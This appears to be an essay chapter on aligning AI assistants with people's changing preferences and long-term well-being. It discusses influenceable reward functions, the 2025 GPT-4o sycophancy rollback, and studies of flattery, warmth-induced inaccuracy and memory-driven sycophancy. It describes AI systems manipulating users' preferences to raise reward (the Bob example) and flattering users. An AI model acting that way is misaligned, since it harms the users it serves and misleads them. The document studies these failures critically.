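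The original definition calls the reward parameters, θ, "static", so they stay fixed while the world changes during the game. Later work has made the robot's model far more detailed but kept θ fixed. Earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible values of θ, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows for roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still draws the human's goal at random once, at the start.

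Hana's wants can change even though θ is fixed. θ could record that she wants to rest when she is tired and to study before an exam, where her tiredness and the exam are part of the state of the world. In the game, the rule connecting her circumstances to her wants never changes. Her preferences are therefore stable, and so is her good if the reward is also meant to measure how well her life goes.

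### Rest or study

Suppose that, from what it has seen, the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to "she wants to rest" and 0.4 to "she wants to study". The right help is worth 10 and the wrong help −10. Asking costs 1, because it disturbs her, and she will answer truthfully. The robot's options are then worth:

- helping her rest: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- helping her study: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2
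- asking first: 10 − 1 = 9.

So the robot should ask. If *p* is the probability that she wants to rest, helping her rest without asking is worth 20*p* − 10, which is more than the 9 from asking only when *p* is above 0.95. Asking is still worthwhile if she sometimes misstates her wish. If she does so one time in ten, asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = 7.

Now add Hana as she will be after her exam next week. For this later self, an evening of rest tonight costs 15 and an evening of study gains 15. The robot asks, and Hana says "rest". Before the cost of asking, the totals are:

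| | Hana tonight | Hana later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot helps her rest | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| The robot helps her study | −10 | 15 | 5 |

Hana answered truthfully, but only about what she wanted tonight. If she had said "study", helping her study would have scored 25. A robot that looks further ahead and counts both selves equally will therefore help her study whatever she says. It expects to score 13 if it doesn't ask and 12 if it does, so it has no reason to ask.

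The robot doesn't have to count both selves equally, but it does have to decide how much weight to give each, which Joan also found difficult with the future Leah. If tonight's Hana gets a weight above 0.6 and the later Hana gets the remainder, "rest" scores higher and her answer matters again. The right choice also depends on what she meant. She may have already thought about the exam and decided that she would do better after a good night's sleep, in which case the robot's −15 is probably wrong. Or she may have been trying not to think about the exam. She would say "rest" either way, so the robot would do better to ask what she will wish tomorrow that she had done.

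Even with an improved question, the robot treats the person's answer only as evidence about the reward, which falls short of respect in Darwall's sense. Designers could add a reward for doing as she asks, but the robot would then obey her because it was rewarded for obeying, and it would disobey her if obeying lost it more reward elsewhere.

### When helping changes the person

In the example, the later Hana wants the same thing whatever the robot does. But if the robot made every evening on the sofa pleasant enough, it might turn her into someone who no longer minded failing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.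 If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

Their framework lets θ change. It now stands for anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. The chance of each next step is

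P(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ),

which means that the system's action *a*ₜ can change the person as well as her surroundings. Each θ comes with its own reward function, and these may disagree about the same event. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

Take Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. As he is now, he rates being shown such things at −100. Once the system has shown him some, he is a conspiracy theorist and rates each further dose at 100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that we score each round by how Bob feels about it at the time. After *n* rounds of conspiracy theories, the total is

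−100 + 100(*n* − 1),

which is 0 after two rounds and positive from the third. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him. Nobody has to program it to manipulate Bob. It looks for the highest total, and changing what he likes is one way to get it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions, where the change can't be undone. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that scores each moment in this way and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

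Making the system plan only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets attention immediately, but users later lose trust in the recommendations. That was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

E. M. Forster imagined an extreme version in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", which Christian discusses. A Machine feeds and houses all of humanity, and infants who seem likely to grow too strong are killed, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in the life it provides. Christian concludes that a carer has to accept people as they are. Reshaping Hana's tastes until the robot can easily satisfy them is a milder form of the same fault. The father who raised his son to want only the family firm kept his model of him accurate in much the same way.

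Some influence is good, though, and we can't distinguish it from bad influence by the numbers alone. Suppose the −100 is a child's first piano lesson and the 100s are the lessons she has after coming to love the instrument. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but most people would want her to have the lessons.

### Eight criteria and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing evaluations a system should serve.

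| Criterion | What the system aims at | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | what the person likes at each moment, as she is at that moment | it gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | what she approves of at the end | it can ignore all her earlier wishes if it wins her over |
| Initial reward | what she wanted at the start | it can hold her to old wishes or make her later self miserable |
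| Natural shifts | what she would have wanted at each stage without the system | it can't help her improve on those wishes |
| Constrained real-time reward | what she likes at each moment, without altering how her wishes develop | it may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | what she likes at the next step only | it is less capable and overlooks later harm |
| Privileged reward | one set of wishes that its designers consider correct | the designers have to decide which set that is |
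| ParetoUD | results at least as good as inaction by the standards of every self she could become | often only inaction qualifies |

Some of these resemble philosophers' views about people. A carer who follows Margo's directive exactly serves her initial wishes. Bykvist's rule for the man deciding whether to marry is close to real-time reward.

A system that serves only a person's original wishes can still have a reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An assistant that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step as a poet would score −10 by his new standards.

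ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under any of these reward functions without getting worse under another. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes. If doing nothing scores 0 for both Hana tonight and Hana later, then helping her rest fails because it scores below 0 for Hana later, and helping her study fails because it scores below 0 for Hana tonight. The robot could still bring her tea, but it couldn't help her with the choice between resting and studying.

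Carroll and colleagues assume throughout this comparison that the system already knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they would change. So even a robot with a complete and lasting model of Hana's preferences would face Joan's problem of deciding which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how often people help each other in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

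### Unsteady answers and lasting values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways designers treat people's wishes as fixed. They may train a system toward a set of values that never changes, or personalise it to the preferences it currently infers for each user. A robot personalised to Hana could therefore still be acting on the preferences she had last spring.

People can also give different answers to the same question within a few days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly. On average, participants changed their answers to these 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard.

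The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. For the 153 participants whose answers and apparent ways of deciding were both less stable, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, its predictions for these people got worse over time. The choices were about strangers' kidneys and the study covered two weeks at most, so it provides little evidence about how fast someone's own good changes. But it shows how hard a change is to interpret. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues found that the choices alone couldn't show which reason applied. A robot should ignore the change if the person was tired, but follow it if the person had worked out what mattered to them.

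Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and commitments to general values, and that people partly form them by interacting with others and with machines. On this view, Hana may have had no settled wish until the robot asked, and "Rest or study?" may get a different answer from "Shall I dim the lights?" They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

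- it should not set her layers of preference against each other
- she should still endorse the outcome when she looks back
- it should not change her preferences too much or too fast
- it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate
- when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a system could change Hana until she endorsed what it had done. The third is meant to prevent this by comparing her expected preferences at each step with those she would have had under some baseline, and capping both the difference at any one step and the sum of the differences. But Kanwal and Tran leave open what the baseline is, how to measure the difference and where to set the caps. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. They object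 that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, but their own proposal avoids this only if somebody decides which changes are acceptable.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) would have the robot represent a person with "thick models of value" instead of preferences. These models separate lasting values from passing wants and represent how one thing matters because of another. A preference ranking contains no reasons, so rest ranked above study looks the same whether it comes from exhaustion, a habit or a considered view about work. If the robot knew that Hana was studying because she wanted to be a vet, and lying down because she had slept badly, it might suggest an early night and an hour's revision before breakfast, which it would not have reached from either answer to its original question.

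Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. The models would also have to change as people revise their values. The researchers want to distinguish changes that someone would endorse after reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation. If Hana thinks it over and decides she doesn't want to be a vet, the robot should stop testing her on anatomy. But if she has lost interest because the robot has spent a year making the sofa more comfortable, it probably shouldn't rely on what she now says she wants.

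## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Owen skipped his sister's fortieth birthday dinner because she had forgotten his birthday. At midnight he describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether he was right. The chatbot could tell him he did what was right for him, or ask how the evening looked to his sister. If Owen has to rate the response on the spot, he will probably prefer the reassurance. A month later, when he and his sister still aren't speaking, he may wish the chatbot had asked about her side.

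Hana's robot tried to learn what Hana wanted, but a chatbot trained on many people's ratings learns what people in general like to read. What it learns can stay accurate for decades, because people have always liked hearing that they were right. The chatbot may therefore have a very stable model of what pleases Owen, but what pleases him may be bad for him. Clara's adviser had a similar problem when his fee depended on her income, though he at least knew what would have been better for her.

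### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It finished the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

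During this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with users or flattery of them.

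A made-up example shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the older signals and 4 on the thumbs, while a flattering one scores 5 on the older signals and 9 on the thumbs. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the older signals have weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply scores 8 − 4*w* overall and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*. The frank reply scores higher when *w* is below 0.375. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter anyone.

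OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response. Users' approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to decide whether to release it, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the A/B test.

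OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the rollback began, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who is bad for them.

### Why a thumbs-up says so little

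Approval is a reasonable guide when people can judge success immediately, as when a programmer runs code a chatbot wrote and sees whether it works. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on approval fails when people talk to a chatbot about their relationships and long-term goals, because what they want to hear often differs from what would serve them.

Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies about family quarrels leave people better off a month later, and half leave them worse off. If users approve of 60 per cent of the good replies and 50 per cent of the bad ones, the probability that an approved reply was good is

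(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55,

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If the bad replies are more flattering and users approve of 80 per cent of them, the probability falls to 0.43, and training on approval will do harm. Collecting a million more ratings wouldn't help. It would only give the developer a more precise estimate of what users approve of.

Some harms come from a series of replies rather than any single one. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the chatbot says that the other person is probably just busy. The answer is comforting and may be true, so a rater has no reason to mark it down. Over several weeks, though, the answers can keep the user from facing what is going on.

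### People who followed the advice

Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, though Owen may not. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run largely from the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 participants from a representative British sample. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60 per cent of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. Even when the problem was very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

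The advice made no measurable difference to their well-being. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where they started. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice reported greater gains than people who didn't, but this was equally true of those who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may have been readier to change something in their lives.

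This is good evidence that one conversation about a problem helps people no more, on average, than one about gardening. But it doesn't show that the advice was useless, because both groups talked to GPT-4o and we can't tell from the trial whether either conversation was better than none. A score for general well-being might also fail to reflect a benefit such as a better-worded job application. And the researchers screened out harmful replies before participants saw them, which ordinary users can't count on.

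In half of the advice conditions, the researchers also gave GPT-4o the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. These participants were slightly more likely to follow the advice than those whose chatbot lacked this information (78 per cent against 74). They also scored 0.05 higher at follow-up, though still no higher than the control group. So more information about the person seems to have helped a little, even though GPT-4o received it only once. It also gave the chatbot more influence, which would be dangerous if the advice were bad.

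*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and others in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. But sycophantic advice may come with good-sounding reasons, and it supports a conclusion the user already wanted to reach.

### Hearing that one was right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels like Owen's. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and others from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault,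 but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

Three experiments then tested what such replies do to people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, a total of 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

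| | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures compare people who received a sycophantic reply with people who received a disapproving one. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of each difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had trouble producing neutral replies because readers often took them as agreement. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case endorsing what they did wasn't sycophancy. But in the imagined disputes, forum users had judged the person to be at fault, and the effects were larger than in the live chats.

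Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it. The word "dependence" in the paper's title is based mainly on this willingness to return. It was only a stated intention, measured right after a single session, so it is weak evidence that people come to depend on such a model. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

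These results complicate the evidence reading. Efforts to learn about a person may be evidence of concern, but agreement seems to have impressed the participants, and agreeing with someone doesn't require learning about them. Sycophantic replies were less likely than non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Yet some participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest". Owen would learn more about an adviser's concern from a question he didn't want to answer than from agreement.

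Newer results are scarcer. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit and ranked the chatbots' higher overall. GPT-4o did better than the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A less sycophantic model may therefore appeal less, even to experts, though the two models differ in many other ways. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the percentages may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

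### Sounding kind to someone who is sad

A chatbot can also become less reliable when its developers change only its manner. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small.

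The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, with a rise of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. They were also worse at correcting users. When the user included a false belief with a question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

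The gap between the warm and original models grew from 6.8 points on plain questions to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Training the models to sound empathetic made them less accurate, especially with the users who might most need accurate answers. This is almost the reverse of the anagram experiment, where empathy seems to have made people more careful about the other person's later good.

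The researchers checked whether the training itself had damaged the models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. When two models were trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, their error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes fell sharply. Something about warmth therefore seems to be responsible for the extra errors. The models may have picked this up from human writing, in which people who are being kind often soften the truth. The later journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The word "can" is important because the experiment doesn't rule out a better way of training a model to be both warm and truthful.

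### What developers say they want

By OpenAI's account, its Model Spec, the document that sets out its intentions for its models, explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet in April 2025 the company released a model that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before. A stated aim affects a model only so far as the developer rewards it in training and tests for it before release. After rolling that model back, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the model. Only measurements of later models can show whether these changes worked.

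Some stated aims may also conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. Their experiment gives both companies a reason to check how warmth affects accuracy. But the researchers added the warmth by their own method, so their error rates don't measure how either company's products behave.

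A developer can also train a model to follow written principles, an approach known as Constitutional AI. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, grant that this approach relies less on ratings, but object that it still generally judges replies one at a time. A principle such as "consider the user's long-term interests" could lead a chatbot to ask Owen about his sister, but the developer still wouldn't find out whether the question did him any good.

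### Training for a later good

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in to this mode, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising. A provider would have to settle three questions that training on approval now settles by default.

Providers could ask users days or weeks later whether they regret a decision, see their situation more clearly, or have made progress toward their goals. Owen's sister isn't using the chatbot and can't rate its replies, so present training doesn't account for what happens to her. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach that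 disagreed with Owen would briefly explain why, referring to his own stated goals, and he could overrule it.

Measuring a reply's long-term effect is the hard part. If Owen is happier in a month, the cause may be one of the chatbot's replies, a call from his sister or a new job. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A large enough trial would average out the other causes, but the number of people needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. For a difference of 0.01, which is a high estimate for a single reply, they need about 157,000 in each.

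Anderson and colleagues describe several ways around this. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side, though someone would first have to confirm that these features lead to better outcomes. A more demanding option is to train a second model to predict the outcome from the conversation so far, and use its predictions to reward each reply. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out.

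A technique called potential-based shaping shows how such predictions can help without changing the goal. Let Φ be the predicted outcome at each point. After each reply, the chatbot receives a bonus equal to the change in the prediction,

Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply).

Suppose Φ starts at 5 for Owen, falls to 4 when the chatbot flatters him, and rises to 7 when it asks about his sister. The bonuses are −1 and +3. When the conversation ends, developers set Φ to 0, which gives a last bonus of −7. The total is −5 whatever the chatbot says, because the predictions in the middle cancel out. The bonuses therefore indicate which reply helped, but they don't change which conversation is best overall. That still depends on the real outcome, which someone has to define.

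Denton and colleagues argue more broadly for the same change. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI systems on what people prefer in the moment while neglecting later consequences. They also worry that users may lose skills and habits without noticing. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI worked more productively at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. Ratings after each task would have reflected the higher productivity but not this gradual loss.

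They also point to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Companies first trained these systems to get clicks, and later to increase what they called long-term value. In practice, this mostly meant whether people kept coming back, which people can also do out of a bad habit. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could have the same problem if it measures satisfaction by continued use.

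### Overruling the coach

Training a chatbot for people's long-term good may seem paternalistic, since someone other than the user seems to decide what that good is. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, hear the reasons for any disagreement and can always override the chatbot. This answers the objection fairly well, because nobody overrides Owen's choice. It also fits Kant's rule about people's own concept of happiness, as long as the coach appeals to goals that Owen really has.

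But the freedom to switch modes weakens the protection. Owen might choose the coach on a calm Sunday afternoon and switch to the concierge at midnight, just when he most needs someone to disagree with him. If the chatbot refused to switch, it would hold him to his earlier wishes against his present ones, as Alice's assistant would if it kept refusing her unhealthy food. Anderson and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the assistant slows down, points out the pattern and asks whether he wants a different mode, much as a good friend might. Still, the participants who preferred sycophantic replies give little reason to expect that the people who most need a coach will choose one. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are formally free to choose.

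Measuring well-being is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues name two standard questionnaires, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Suppose the chatbot persuades Owen that he is better off without his sister, and a month later he reports being more satisfied with his life. A hedonist would count this as a success if he really feels better, but an objective list theorist could say that he has lost some fellowship, a loss the questionnaire didn't record. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being also differ between cultures, and they want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Stating this clearly would let users object to the standard, but it wouldn't show that the standard was right.

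Looking further ahead may even add to the danger, because some ways of making people easier to please work only for a system that plans several steps ahead, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. A chatbot rewarded for Owen's answers to a questionnaire next month would have more time to change what he expects of life than one rewarded for tonight's thumbs-up. Follow-up questionnaires can also be intrusive, and the people who answer them may not be typical.

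These are reasons to be careful about training on later well-being, but they are weaker reasons against measuring it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate chatbots, and training on them only once researchers have validated the measures. A developer that only evaluates can compare two versions of a model by how thousands of users are doing a month later, without having to attribute any user's well-being to a particular reply. A chatbot that has never been rewarded for users' questionnaire answers has also had less opportunity to learn how to get people like Owen to give favorable ones.

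## An AI companion that remembers its user

Idris talks to an AI companion most evenings. In March, a few weeks after his wife died, he told it that he couldn't bear company and wanted quiet nights at home. By October he misses his choir. When he asks the companion one evening what he should do that night, it suggests a film on the sofa, saying that he prefers to be alone.

The aunt who bought the chess book made much the same mistake, but the companion talks to Idris nearly every day and has notes on what he has told it.

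### What the companion keeps

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers add a separate memory system. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system extracts short snippets from a conversation and stores them. When the user returns, it retrieves the snippets that look relevant and inserts them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. So each evening, all the model has from its earlier conversations with Idris is a few lines about him in the prompt.

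OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that users have asked ChatGPT to remember from information it draws from their past chats. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may bring it up when she asks what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also sorted through old chats in the background, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". The Decoder reports that users can now read and correct a summary of what it has kept, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

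Such notes can be plentiful and accurate without showing what matters to the person. Suppose the companion has stored that Idris likes thrillers, that he takes his coffee black, and that singing got him through his father's death. If it searches for notes that resemble the question "What should I do tonight?", it may find the thrillers and miss the singing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses its own instructions for writing a memory, which ask for a description of the user's personality in at most 20 sentences. This gives a model a sketch of what the user is like rather than an account of what would be good for them.

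Designers can have a companion rank its memories by importance. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simulated town whose characters use a language model to score their memories for importance as well as relevance. A companion could do the same with its memories of Idris, but somebody would have to decide what makes a memory important. How often he mentions something may not show how much he would miss it.

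Saved memories also tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the companion has 100 notes about Idris's preferences, and each has a 10 per cent chance every year of ceasing to be true, then about 27 will be out of date after three years (100 × (1 − 0.9³)). The companion may still have all 100 word for word, but this stability helps Idris only where the notes are still accurate.

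OpenAI says its newer memory is much better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures for 2025 and 2026, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These figures don't measure whether users are better off.

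### Whether memory improves the advice

An adviser who knows nothing about someone's circumstances can give advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for that person. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), researchers scored a chatbot's health and financial advice with and without considering who had asked for it. When highly vulnerable users included more about themselves in their questions, the safety of the advice rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale. Even then, evaluators who ignored the users' circumstances rated it about a point safer than evaluators who considered them did. So the chatbot made some use of what people told it, but not enough.

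People don't clearly prefer answers that draw on stored memories of them, however. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one that used their stored memories and one that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the answer without it 41.9 per cent of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When the model was instructed to include personal details wherever it could, they preferred the answer with memory 34.6 per cent of the time and the answer without it 49.3 per cent of the time. Automatic evaluators chose the personalised answers considerably more often than people did, so a developer who relied on them would probably personalise answers too much.

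The participants judged which answer people would rather receive, and Owen showed that such preferences can be a poor guide to a person's good. The participants' judgments weren't very consistent either. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68 per cent of the time. Still, the result counts against the assumption that an assistant serves people better simply by using more of what it knows about them.

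Memory can also make a model more sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or defends the wrong side of a moral question on which most people agree. They later asked a model the same question. They measured sycophancy by how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer when it had the conversation history, counting only questions it answered correctly without that history. The results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems were as follows.

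| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes did much more damage than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is extraction, which tends to keep what the user said and lose the assistant's reply. In a further test with Mem0, the rate for moral questions was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1 per cent when it had challenged it, so the challenge made almost no difference. The rate fell to 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the correction.

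Suppose Idris says his daughter only rings him out of duty, and the companion points out that she drove four hours to see him in June. If the system saves only his remark, the companion may advise him a month later as though the remark were true. Bensal and colleagues found that storing the assistant's replies too, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy. They also found that memory was about as effective at correcting models as at corrupting them. When the user had been right and the model wrong, notes from the conversation led the model to switch to the right answer in 72 to 87 per cent of the moral cases. So the model seems to follow the notes, and whether this helps the user depends on whether they are true.

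*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a research team at Meta, separated the effect of knowing who the user is from the effect of having more text to read. It counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something it should correct or qualify. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by almost 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate slightly.

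The users in both studies were synthetic, so the percentages don't measure how often real companions go wrong. But *OP-Bench* (2026) found similar problems, with more deferential language in replies when memory was on and more excessive personalisation from the more sophisticated memory systems. The small effect on Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that developers can largely avoid the problem, at least in tests like these.

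### Weeks of company

Idris might say that he doesn't use the companion for advice. He likes having someone to talk to, and it remembers his wife's name.

Experiments support him over short periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews studies in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, including over a week of use, apparently because people felt heard. It relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed for wellness reported better emotional and general well-being than students who weren't given the app.

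In another experiment, people exchanged texts every day with either a random human peer or a chatbot, and the human peer did better. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier days. Comparing a companion app with no app has a different weakness, because any pleasant daily routine might help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addressed this by comparing people who talked to Replika, a popular companion app, with a control group who played word games. To find out what memory contributes, researchers would need to give two groups the same companion, with its memory switched off for one group.

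Surveys of people who already use companions are less encouraging. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, although heavier use of chatbots in general went with higher well-being. People with few friends offline were more likely to use chatbots for company, so loneliness may explain much of the lower well-being, but the study found no evidence that companionship use weakened the link between having few friends and lower well-being. The title of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives a possible mechanism, which is that sustained use predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction".

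Idris's case could fit both sets of results. In March the companion may have got him through evenings when he would otherwise have talked to nobody. By October it may be keeping him from the choir. A better memory would make it better company, so it could increase both the benefit in March and the harm in October.

### Friendship and benevolence

Even if developers solved these problems and the companion had an accurate, up-to-date account of what mattered to Idris, it might still resemble Clara's adviser, who knew her well but cared only about his fee.

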